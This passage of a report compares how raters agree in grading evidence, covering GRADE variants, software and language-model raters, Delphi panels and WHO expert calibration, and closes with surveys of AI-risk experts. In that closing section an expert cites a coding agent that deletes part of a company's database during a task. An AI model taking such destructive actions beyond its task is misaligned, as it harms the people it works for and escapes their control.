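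Raters can also train themselves by discussing their ratings and writing down what they decide. *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* describes a team that used AGREE II, an instrument for judging how well a group has developed a medical guideline. In the first round, the intraclass correlations for its domains ranged from −0.09 to 0.66. They rose to between 0.43 and 0.81 after a consensus meeting, and to between 0.84 and 0.93 after the team introduced a workbook of structured guidance. Agreement stayed about as high when the team later updated its search and reassessed the guidelines.

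Each round built on the one before, so practice may explain some of the gain. But the order of events suggests that a meeting to settle the score for one guideline helps only with that guideline, while a written rule about what an item means also applies to the next one. A second team can also use the rule without having attended the meeting.

### Checklists and software

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. SAQAT, the tool whose ratings differed so much from ordinary GRADE assessments, combines a checklist with a statistical model that converts the answers into a probability for each level of certainty. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) reports how closely two of its co-authors agreed when they separately applied SAQAT to 28 meta-analyses. Weighted kappa for the overall rating was 0.79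 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.93). It was 1 for risk of bias and for imprecision, and lowest for publication bias, at 0.63. The weights were quadratic, so ratings one level apart received most of the credit given to an exact match.

Some of this agreement arose because the model gives little weight to questions on which the raters disagreed. The two researchers agreed poorly or moderately on several questions about bias, including whether investigators had reported their results selectively, yet their ratings for risk of bias matched perfectly. They agreed very little on whether the patients and treatments in the studies matched the question under review. This hardly affected their ratings for indirectness, because the model gives most weight to whether the studies measured a substitute for the outcome that matters. Whether this weighting improves or worsens the ratings depends on how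 important the questions it discounts are.

The second part of the study compared SAQAT with manual grading on 15 Cochrane reviews in mental health. An experienced reviewer who had never used GRADE applied the software, and a member of the GRADE working group graded the same evidence by hand. Their overall ratings differed in 12 of the 15 reviews, and weighted kappa was 0.11. The researchers then changed how the model treated inconsistency and poor reporting, which cut the disagreements to seven and raised kappa to 0.35. They made these changes after seeing the results for the same 15 reviews, so the adjusted model might do worse on new ones. With so few reviews, the true kappa could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.8.

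SAQAT gave the lower rating in nearly all the disagreements. It adds up small faults from every domain, whereas the human grader ignored any fault too small to lower the rating by a full level. Both approaches have support within GRADE. Graders take off whole levels, but *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) lists "ignoring the continuum of certainty ratings" among the common pitfalls.

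Wu, Chung and colleagues in China developed another alternative to GRADE, the Clinical and Health Intervention Meta-analysis Evidence RAting System (CHIMERAS). In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, they randomly assigned raters to one of the two systems, trained them in it, and had both groups rate the evidence in the same 100 Cochrane reviews. The table shows their results, except for the third row, which was calculated from the first with the Spearman–Brown formula.

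| | GRADE | CHIMERAS |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, individual raters | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Intraclass correlation, consensus ratings of pairs | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Expected for the average of two raters, by formula | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Reviews rated low or very low | 77% | 10% |
| Reviews rated high or very high | 11% | 54% |

CHIMERAS raters agreed more than GRADE raters, although the confidence intervals for individual raters overlap slightly (0.28 to 0.49 for GRADE and 0.44 to 0.64 for CHIMERAS). The trial's developers had designed one of the two systems, which gave them an interest in the result.

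The last two rows matter more to people who use the ratings. At least 67 of the 100 reviews must have been rated low or very low under GRADE and higher under CHIMERAS, including at least 31 that were high or very high under CHIMERAS. An agency that switched from GRADE to CHIMERAS would therefore get more consistent ratings, but much of its evidence would be rated high instead of low. The agreement figures don't show which system's ratings are more accurate.

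### Simplified rules

Core GRADE, the simplified version published in 2025, is meant to reduce several of the disagreements that earlier studies found. Its flow charts show raters which question to answer next and what to do with the answer. The GRADE working group has not formally endorsed it.

For imprecision, raters first choose a threshold, either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. Guyatt and colleagues left out thresholds for moderate and large effects because users had found them difficult. Raters then compare the confidence interval with the chosen threshold, as in ordinary GRADE. In a review of steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the lower dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. It included both an important benefit and an important harm, so the rater should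 lower the certainty by two levels.

For inconsistency, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, tell raters to look at a plot of the study results and ask three questions in order:

1. Do the estimates differ substantially, with little overlap between their confidence intervals?
2. If so, do many of the estimates fall on opposite sides of the chosen threshold?
3. If so, does a credible difference between groups of patients or treatments explain the disagreement?

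The rater lowers the certainty only after answering yes to the first two questions and no to the third. When there is only one study, the rater does not lower it for inconsistency. That rule would have helped the reviewers at the University of Alberta, who marked down the largest bronchiolitis trial partly because a single trial cannot show consistency.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agreement under Core GRADE and ordinary GRADE. Agreement on imprecision would probably rise if all raters received the same threshold, since the lack of one caused much of the trouble in Hartling's study. If raters set their own thresholds, they might just disagree at that earlier step instead, because two raters can follow the flow chart perfectly and still reach different ratings, as in the pneumonia example. Guyatt and colleagues also advise raters who are unsure whether to take off one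 level or two to consider whether "likely" or "may" better describes the effect, but raters with different impressions of the evidence could choose different words.

The new rules might even lower agreement on inconsistency. Hartling's reviewers agreed best on this domain when they could use cut-offs for I², the statistic for variation between studies. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues warn that I² can mislead and prefer visual inspection. For example, very large trials that found risk reductions of 20% and 25% could produce a high I², although no doctor would treat patients differently because of the gap. Raters who stopped using the cut-offs would avoid treating that gap as important, but they would also lose a number that everyone reads the same way.

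A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning raters to ordinary GRADE, Core GRADE with supplied thresholds, or Core GRADE with thresholds they choose themselves.

### Language models as raters

Software is best judged by how well its ratings match those of careful people. Most published figures for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, concern risk of bias in single trials, which is only one part of a GRADE rating. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mapped the field and found 12 tools in studies published up to February 2025. Most of the tools assessed individual studies, and half needed human supervision.

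*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared ChatGPT o3, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 with a human reference standard. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the older version of Cochrane's checklist for trials, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2, the newer and more complicated version.

People also struggle with RoB 2. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* found limited agreement between ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors. It cites an earlier study in which kappa between human raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 across Cochrane reviews, and another in which assessing one trial took almost six hours of staff time on average. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) found that the model agreed with human reviewers more often than some human reviewers agree with one another, but less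 often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

Unreliable human ratings also limit how well a model can score against them. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* reports that a model reached about 75% accuracy on RoB 2, and acknowledges that inconsistent human judgments probably caused some of the mismatches. If the human ratings had a reliability of 0.50, even a rater who was always right would correlate with them at only about 0.71.

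The models named in these studies came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would do. Narrower questions were easier even for models of that older generation. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a language model answered 27 yes-or-no questions about the quality of systematic reviews, with a kappa above 0.60 on each.

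One of the few figures for agreement on the overall rating comes from URSE, a program that follows an algorithm. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested it on 115 Cochrane reviews. Its overall ratings matched those of human evaluators 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy was 0.97 for the number of participants, 0.98 for the quality of the review's methods, 0.90 for variation between studies and 0.73 for risk of bias. If errors on these four components were independent and any one of them made the overall rating wrong, the overall rating would be right about 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.73), which is close to the observed figure. Small disagreements on each component can thus add up to a large one on the final grade, for people as well as for software.

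Even if the software were perfect, human choices would still affect the result. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what a reviewer must specify when a language model helps with the rating, including the exact question, the threshold, the smallest important difference for each outcome, the statistical model, and how much of the evidence must come from high-risk studies before the rating falls. Human raters have differed on these same choices. Two teams that make them differently could get different grades from the same program, as may have happened when Minozzi's assessors used CINeMA on the stroke network.

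The GRADE working group is building its own tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-enabled GRADE* that it will use explicit decision rules under human oversight, with generative AI functions to follow later. They are still evaluating the rules and the first version of the program.

Agencies should be careful about counting a language model as a second rater. In the study of yes-or-no questions, the model assessed the same reviews 60 times and never changed its answers to 18 of the 27 questions. These runs are not 60 independent opinions, because a mistake that comes from the model's training can recur every time. Panels that all relied on the same model would therefore agree with one another even when it was wrong.

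### Why discussion may not bring panels together

The AHRQ test is one of the few studies of evidence grading that measured agreement both before and after discussion. The table shows the AC1 values Berkman and colleagues reported for 22 reviewers working alone and for the 11 pairs after the partners had settled their differences. The domain scores are for randomized trials.

| Judgment | Reviewers working alone | Reconciled pairs |
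|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Directness | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Overall grade | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Agreement on consistency and precision was clearly higher between pairs than between individuals, although the confidence intervals overlap. Berkman and colleagues call reconciliation a critical step in scoring the domains, but agreement on the overall grade, which is the one readers see, barely changed.

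The likely reason is that discussion corrects a reviewer's error only if their partner notices it. If a reviewer has overlooked a trial with the opposite result, their partner can point to it in the table. But much of the disagreement about overall grades came from how reviewers combined their scores, and partners usually worked at the same center. If both had learned the same method there, neither would have challenged it. Working separately, partners had given the same grade in about 46% of cases, compared with 39% for two reviewers picked at random from the whole group. Shared habits could explain this gap, but so could chance.

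Another problem for larger panels is that discussion changes how much each member's opinion counts. Suppose each member's own rating has a reliability of 0.40 and members make independent errors. As calculated earlier, the average of ten members' ratings has a reliability of 0.87. If, after discussion, the final rating gives half the weight to one confident member and splits the rest equally among the other nine, the reliability falls to 0.71. If everyone defers completely to the confident member, it falls to 0.40, the same as for one person working alone.

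In all three cases, the members might all agree on a rating, but a second panel with a different confident member could all agree on another.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested how discussion affects agreement on the scoring of grant applications. They formed four panels of experienced US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers, who all scored the same pool of applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more closely than before, but the four panels agreed less closely with one another.

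NIH reviewers score grant applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). In video recordings of review meetings, Pier and colleagues found that members often commented on whether a colleague's score matched the criticisms he or she had just made. Such remarks help a panel agree on what a 3 or a 4 means, but each panel does this separately, so one may become stricter while another becomes more lenient. Evidence panels could come to differ in the same way over what counts as a "serious" problem.

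*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) examined the ratings that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. It found no agreement about which applications were better or how to translate a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The AHRQ reviewers similarly turned identical domain scores into different grades. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they probably differed little in quality, which would lower any reliability coefficient.

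Fogelholm, Leppinen and colleagues (2012) compared discussion with simple averaging in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, and both panels evaluated the same 65 proposals. Discussion did not raise agreement between the panels. The weighted kappa was 0.23 for the scores given after discussion, and also 0.23 when the researchers averaged the reviewers' separate scores instead.

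In the trial of CHIMERAS, pairs who reached a consensus with CHIMERAS agreed better than averaging alone would predict (0.78 against 0.70), while pairs using GRADE agreed slightly less than predicted (0.52 against 0.55). Both differences are within the margin of error.

These results suggest that discussion helps panels agree when members can check a disputed point against the evidence, as with an overlooked trial. It helps much less when the dispute is about standards, such as how good an application must be to deserve a 2. Panels need those standards in writing before they meet, because otherwise each panel will set its own.

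### Structuring the discussion

The simplest protection is to have members record their ratings and reasons before anyone speaks. This keeps the first speaker from influencing everyone else and gives shy or junior members a position to defend. Members may still abandon their ratings once a more senior colleague objects.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, guards against that pressure by keeping answers anonymous. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. An organizer then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, ideally with the reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organizer usually reports the median. Experts can change their minds without embarrassment, and they cannot tell whether an argument came from a famous professor or a recent graduate.

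Delphi answers normally move closer together from round to round, but this is weak evidence that the experts have learned anything, because some may only be moving towards the median they were shown. A summary that gives only numbers also leaves out the arguments. In a purely numerical Delphi, EFSA's experts would have seen some high answers for method 4 but not the evidence on botulism behind them, so they would have had no reason to follow them.

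The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a medical method that borrows from Delphi, had mixed results in a direct test of between-panel agreement. Nine experts privately rate, from 1 to 9, how well an operation suits each of many kinds of patient. They then meet, see the spread of the group's ratings, discuss the differences and rate everything again in private. They don't have to reach a consensus. In *The reproducibility of a method to identify the overuse and underuse of medical procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) formed three separate panels for operations that restore blood flow to the heart and three for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb.

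Kappa among the three panels was 0.83 for identifying patients who needed a heart operation, 0.52 for identifying patients for whom one was inappropriate, and 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomies. When the researchers applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by a factor of two between panels. The study had no comparison group of panels that held ordinary meetings, so we can't tell how much the procedure helped. But it suggests that panels using careful procedures agree far better than chance and still differ enough to affect a hospital's record.

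EFSA's facilitators have also used the Sheffield method, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. As in the heat-treatment exercise, experts first make private judgments, then discuss them, and finally give the view that an impartial observer would hold. The facilitator encourages quiet members to speak and restrains dominant ones. Because the final step asks for the observer's view, experts can move away from their first answers without conceding that a colleague was right.

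Unlike a numerical Delphi, this approach lets an expert explain a fact that the others do not know. But the final range can depend on the facilitator, as it may have for method 4. No study seems to have given two Sheffield groups the same evidence and compared their conclusions, so the approach's effect on agreement between panels is unknown.

An organizer could combine the strengths of these methods by having members rate separately and give reasons, discuss those reasons, and then rate again in private. The median would be the panel's answer. Publishing the first and second ratings would let readers see whether discussion had changed members' opinions or only discouraged members from expressing them.

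### What rules can discard

Telling raters to rate every randomized trial "high" and everything else "low" would make them agree perfectly, but their ratings would contain no information beyond the study design. Real rules are much better, though they also lose some information if they exclude facts that a competent rater would consider.

Procedures that raise agreement can exclude information that experts would otherwise use. When EFSA assessed heat treatments, a rule requiring experts to adopt the statistical model's result would have made any two panels agree exactly, but it would also have excluded the evidence on botulism that helped to change the group's answer for method 4. In the SAQAT study, the human grader once lowered a rating for risk of bias because of what he knew about the treatment area, and none of the software's questions covered this.

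People who favor rules can reply that judgment is often less valuable than it feels. Five pairs of AHRQ reviewers turned identical scores into three different grades, and it seems unlikely that each pair knew something relevant that the others didn't. Evidence from other fields also supports the use of rules. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 comparisons between experts' predictions and those of formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. But those formulas could be checked against what later happened to the patients, whereas nobody has fitted GRADE's rules to a record of which estimates turned out to be right.

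Errors in a fixed rule are also easier to find than errors in human judgment, because they recur each time the rule is applied. Llewellyn and colleagues noticed that SAQAT downgraded evidence too much for inconsistency, changed two of its settings, and removed much of the disagreement at once. Correcting the same fault in hundreds of human graders would take years of training.

Most people who favor rules would let raters override them for a stated reason, so the two sides are closer than they seem. If overrides are allowed, the order of the steps matters. Kamso's raters saw the program's suggestion before they judged the evidence, which made it easy to accept. If raters graded first and then saw the rule's rating, each override would be deliberate and explained in writing. An agency could then check whether different raters override the rule in the same cases. If they do, they probably know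 something the rule omits, and the agency can add it. If each rater overrides it in different cases, the exceptions are more likely to reflect personal habit.

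## Does agreement show that the ratings are right?

Raters who agree may all be wrong, because a shared training course, rule or bias can lead them to the same mistake. Reliability sets only an upper limit on validity. The correlation between ratings and the truth cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, but it may be zero even when the reliability is 1.

If a panel graded every body of evidence "very low", its members would always agree with one another and with any other panel that did the same. But a doctor reading their ratings could not tell a treatment tested in twenty large trials from one tested in a single small trial. Later research would hardly ever prove the panel wrong, because "very low" means only that the panel is very unsure of the estimate. Someone could discover the problem only by checking the estimates against later research and finding that some held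 up and others did not, although all had the same grade.

### Do highly graded estimates last?

If an estimate is close to the true effect, new trials should not move it much. *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, by Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, points out that GRADE's definition of certainty therefore implies a testable prediction. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested it on 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had graded high, each with more than eight randomized trials. They treated the final pooled estimates as the truth, then cut each body of evidence back to an earlier stage, such as its first four or six trials, and wrote up that portion as if no other trials existed.

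This produced 160 documents. Thirteen professional reviewers, who did not know the final results, graded them using the AHRQ's version of GRADE. Two reviewers graded each document separately and then settled their differences. An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. The researchers used three definitions of "similar".

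The reviewers agreed moderately well before they conferred, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68), which matches the figure calculated earlier for a single member of the GRADE working group. But their final grades were poor predictors of whether estimates would stay stable. In a survey, 208 producers and users of reviews expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to stay stable, but Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71–76% did. This shortfall may be chance, since only 17 documents received a high grade and two or three more stable estimates would have closed the gap. Respondents expected no more than 33% of estimates with the lowest grade, "insufficient", to stay stable, but 54% did even on the strictest definition of stability.

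The C index measures how well grades separate stable estimates from unstable ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one stable and one unstable estimate in which the stable one had the higher grade, with ties counting as half. Perfect grading scores 1, and random grading scores 0.50 on average. The panel that grades everything "very low" would also score 0.50, because every pair would be a tie. The reviewers scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition of stability, so their grades separated stable from unstable estimates only slightly better than that panel's would.

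The design probably made low grades look less accurate than they are. Every body of evidence in the sample had eventually earned a high grade, so the sample left out early findings that later trials had made less certain. Weak early evidence was therefore more likely to prove right in this sample than in medicine generally. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that many low or insufficient grades are too strict. The researchers had little reason to want a poor result, since two of them belonged to the GRADE working group and three had helped write the guidance they were testing.

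*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 150 Cochrane reviews with their original ratings, whatever those were. Review teams had updated all 150 reviews with new data between 2016 and 2021. The table shows how often the main result kept the same direction and the same statistical significance.

| Original rating | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
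|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty results held up much better here than in the earlier study, but the three lower ratings did little to help predict which results would last. The C index calculated from this table is 0.60, close to the AHRQ reviewers' result, and it falls to 0.52 without the high-certainty reviews. The number of faults reviewers had recorded was a more consistent guide than the rating. Of the results with no faults, 93% were unchanged, compared with 75% of those with one fault, 68% with two and 62% with three.

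The test was also slightly easier for results rated high. If standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, the typical update added about 32% more data to the high-certainty reviews and 35% to 64% more to the others.

In the updated reviews, results rated high usually lasted, while results with any lower rating often changed. This suggests that a disagreement between high and moderate matters more to readers than one between low and very low, but linear weighted kappa penalizes both equally.

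Stability is also an imperfect substitute for truth. If every trial of a drug has the same flaw, each new trial will confirm the wrong answer.

### Testing the experts instead of their answers

Food-safety panels often estimate quantities that nobody has measured, so there may be no later result to compare with their answers. In 2013 and 2014, for example, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked 72 experts to estimate what shares of diarrhea, hepatitis A and lead exposure come from food, water, soil, animals and other sources in 14 subregions of the world. It also tested the experts on questions whose answers the organizers knew or would soon learn.

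For *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016), interviewers asked each expert ten or more of these calibration questions by telephone, and the experts could not look anything up. One question asked how many laboratory-confirmed cases of *Campylobacter* infection, a common kind of food poisoning, the EU would report per 100,000 people for 2012. For every question, the experts gave a median and a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

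The organizers scored the answers with the Classical Model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. It gives each expert two scores.

The first is statistical accuracy, or calibration. If an expert's ranges are well judged, about 5% of true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above the range. The model compares these expected shares (p) with the observed shares (s) over n questions:

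2n × Σ s ln(s / p)

A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into a score from 0 to 1, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose three experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the ten answers, four below the median and five above it, which gives a score of 0.68. The second's contain six, with both hits and misses split evenly above and below the median, for a score of 0.10. The third's contain four, split in the same way, for a score of 0.002.

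An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges. Ranges that contained all ten answers, with five above the expert's median estimates and five below, would score 0.55 however wide they were. The second score, informativeness, therefore rewards narrow ranges and penalizes an expert who is vague about everything, like the panel that grades everything "very low".

An expert's weight is the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a chosen threshold get no weight. Accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness scores, so giving narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy.

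### What the scores showed

Only four of the 72 experts reached an accuracy score of 0.05, a lenient standard that the expert whose ranges contained six answers out of ten would have met. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 29% of experts reached that score in other studies using the method, and attributes the difference to the remote interviews and the inexperience of both the experts and the interviewers. The table compares the individual experts with two ways of combining them.

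| | Average informativeness | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 1.56 | 4 of 72 reached 0.05 |
| Panels, equal weights | 0.51 | Acceptable |
| Panels, weighted by score | 1.14 | 111 of 112 reached 0.05 |

Equal weighting gave accurate panel results, even though individual members were inaccurate, because the members disagreed. Their ranges were too narrow and often barely overlapped, so averaging them gave a wide spread that usually included the truth. Closer agreement in these panels could have made the published answer worse, because if all the members had given the same narrow range, the average would have been as overconfident as each of them.

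Weighting experts by score recovered much of the lost precision but slightly reduced accuracy. It also reduced the influence of the most confident experts. They tended to be the least accurate (the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy scores was −0.40), so a panel that deferred to its most confident member would often have relied on one of its less accurate experts.

Performance weights outperformed equal weights less consistently than in other studies. They produced a higher combined score in 69% of the 112 panels according to Aspinall and colleagues, or 62% according to Hald and colleagues, compared with 97% of 33 panels elsewhere. Even these figures overstate the advantage, because the organizers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. The panels also shared many members, so they amount to far fewer than 112 independent tests.

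### Does skill on test questions carry over?

Calibration questions about matters such as a region's vegetable imports may reveal little about whether an expert knows how people catch hepatitis A. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) also explains that experts had to answer the calibration questions from memory but could spend four weeks consulting sources and colleagues on the real ones. An expert who has a poor memory but is excellent at research would therefore receive too little weight.

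Defenders of the method reply that the questions measure how well experts judge the limits of their knowledge, not whether they know the exact figures. Hoffmann and colleagues consider it essential to draw the questions from the experts' own field, because this ability may vary by subject. There is also some evidence that the ability carries over from one question to another. Aspinall and colleagues report that when researchers in other studies set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better than equal weights.

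That reply is persuasive up to a point. It shows that skill carries over between calibration questions, all of which have measured answers. Nobody has managed to measure the answers to the real questions, which may be harder in ways that the test cannot capture. Aspinall and colleagues accept that nobody can validate the experts' answers to those questions until someone observes the true values.

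The calibration scores cannot show which experts on the hepatitis A panel were right. Three of the six gave estimates in line with earlier national studies, which attributed between 6% and 12% of cases to food, and the other three gave much higher ones. The weighted result for western Europe was 42%, with a range from 2% to 75%.

WHO has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 160 experts and 13 calibration questions for each panel (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*). The experts could first practice on six questions and see how many of the correct answers fell within their ranges. All the calibration questions were about past figures, which the researchers call "not ideal" but the best option when future figures are unavailable.

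Some of the experts' estimates were implausible despite the calibration scores. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates for two of 29 hazards were replaced after specialist task forces reviewed the results. The estimates for *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that cats spread, were inconsistent with its life cycle, and those for the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* conflicted with field data. Calibration questions about food supply and disease statistics would probably not have revealed these biological errors.

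### When can anyone check a rating?

Checking whether ratings are right requires many of them. A single high-certainty estimate that does not hold up may be bad luck, and even with the 29 high-certainty estimates in the updated reviews, the true share that hold up could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%. Some forecasts of AI risk give one probability for one distant event, and nobody can score an expert on that alone. The cases must also differ enough to show whether the rater can tell them apart.

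Checking a rating also requires later evidence that does not depend on the original judgment. A laboratory could test the EFSA experts' disputed answer on method 4 by heating spores to 130°C and counting the survivors. A second panel's opinion is a weaker test. WHO's first group attributed 51–76% of *Campylobacter* infections to food, depending on the subregion, and its second group attributed 45–71%. Nane and colleagues showed the second group the first group's estimates, so the two sets of estimates were not independent.

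Even good later evidence can't properly test an earlier estimate if the question has changed. WHO redrew its subregions between the two studies, so their results are not exactly comparable. The list of possible answers can matter just as much. The first WHO study attributed 87% of foodborne infections with the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in western Europe to fruit, nuts and vegetables, whereas Havelaar and colleagues (2008) had attributed only 21% to produce in the Netherlands. The Dutch experts attributed almost half of the cases to beef, lamb and seafood. WHO's organizers had left those foods off the list for this parasite, so its experts could include them only under "other food".

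## How much do experts on AI hazards agree today?

Experts on AI hazards disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are, but agree more about who is most exposed to harm. Little is known about how closely they agree on the quality of the evidence, because surveys usually ask how probable a harm is or how much it matters. Nobody appears to have given several raters the same studies of an AI hazard and compared their separate ratings of certainty, as Mustafa and colleagues did in medicine.

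### Certainty, probability and importance

Suppose an AI model solves 22 of 40 hacking exercises. Two experts might both consider this weak evidence about real attacks, because nobody was defending the computers. One might still give a 5% probability that AI-aided attacks will cost more than $100 billion in the next five years, and the other 40%, because the evidence is so limited that each has to rely on general expectations about the technology. Another two experts might agree on 10% but disagree about whether a government should deal with cyberattacks or unemployment first.

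Experts who agree on a probability may therefore still disagree about the evidence. One may answer 10% after studying decades of insurance claims, while another answers 10% because it seems a reasonable guess about something unknown. If a survey collects only probabilities, its readers cannot distinguish these two answers.

Experts give very different probabilities for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The survey of 111 AI experts found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried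 people are more likely to learn them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and read one another's comments. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

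For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

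The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column is an estimate of how much individual experts differed, calculated from the confidence interval and the number of experts who claimed knowledge of the risk.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Experts | Standard deviation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 | 27 points |
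| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 | 29 points |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 | 20 points |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 | 20 points |

The confidence intervals look fairly narrow because they describe the average of many experts' answers. The individual answers were much further apart, even if the true standard deviations are slightly smaller because some experts skipped the question. For dangerous capabilities, which include deception and weapons design, the average and spread would be the same if three quarters of the experts answered 6% and one quarter answered 68%. Many other patterns would fit too, but a minister who reads "21.5%" may be reading a figure that few experts gave. Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe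 and disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as power centralization and AI misalignment.

Some of this spread probably comes from the wording of the questions. A "catastrophic" outcome could be a $100 billion wave of fraud or a worldwide dictatorship, so experts may have had very different events in mind. A loss of $50 billion fit no level, because "severe" losses stopped at $10 billion. Experts also disagreed about what it means for an AI system to have goals. Some commented that AI has none, and another replied that a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task is pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one. Two experts who expected the same accidents could therefore have rated the risk of AI pursuing such goals differently.

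The experts agreed more about how vulnerable different groups are. They rated seven groups, such as AI developers, users and affected members of the public, from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it (their supplement gives the second figure as 50%). Ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for ratings with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

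That rule exaggerates the contrast. The median can be 5, the top of the scale, only if at least half of the experts chose 5, so a rating with that median is always close to meeting the second condition. The median can be 3 even if far fewer than half chose 3. If 35% of experts chose 2, 30% chose 3 and 35% chose 4, the rating would fail even though every expert was within one point of the median.

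Better data could settle many of the disputes about vulnerability, but not those about responsibility, which the experts also rated. Whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers do with it depends on one's view of blame. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have named each one.

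Saeri and colleagues report agreement at the end of the study, which does not show how much the experts converged from round to round. In later rounds, the survey form contained each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so other researchers could measure how much the answers changed. Experts across the whole field may also agree less than this group did. Only 20% of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and people worried about AI may be more willing to spend hours rating its risks.

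### Nine experts and one ransomware gang

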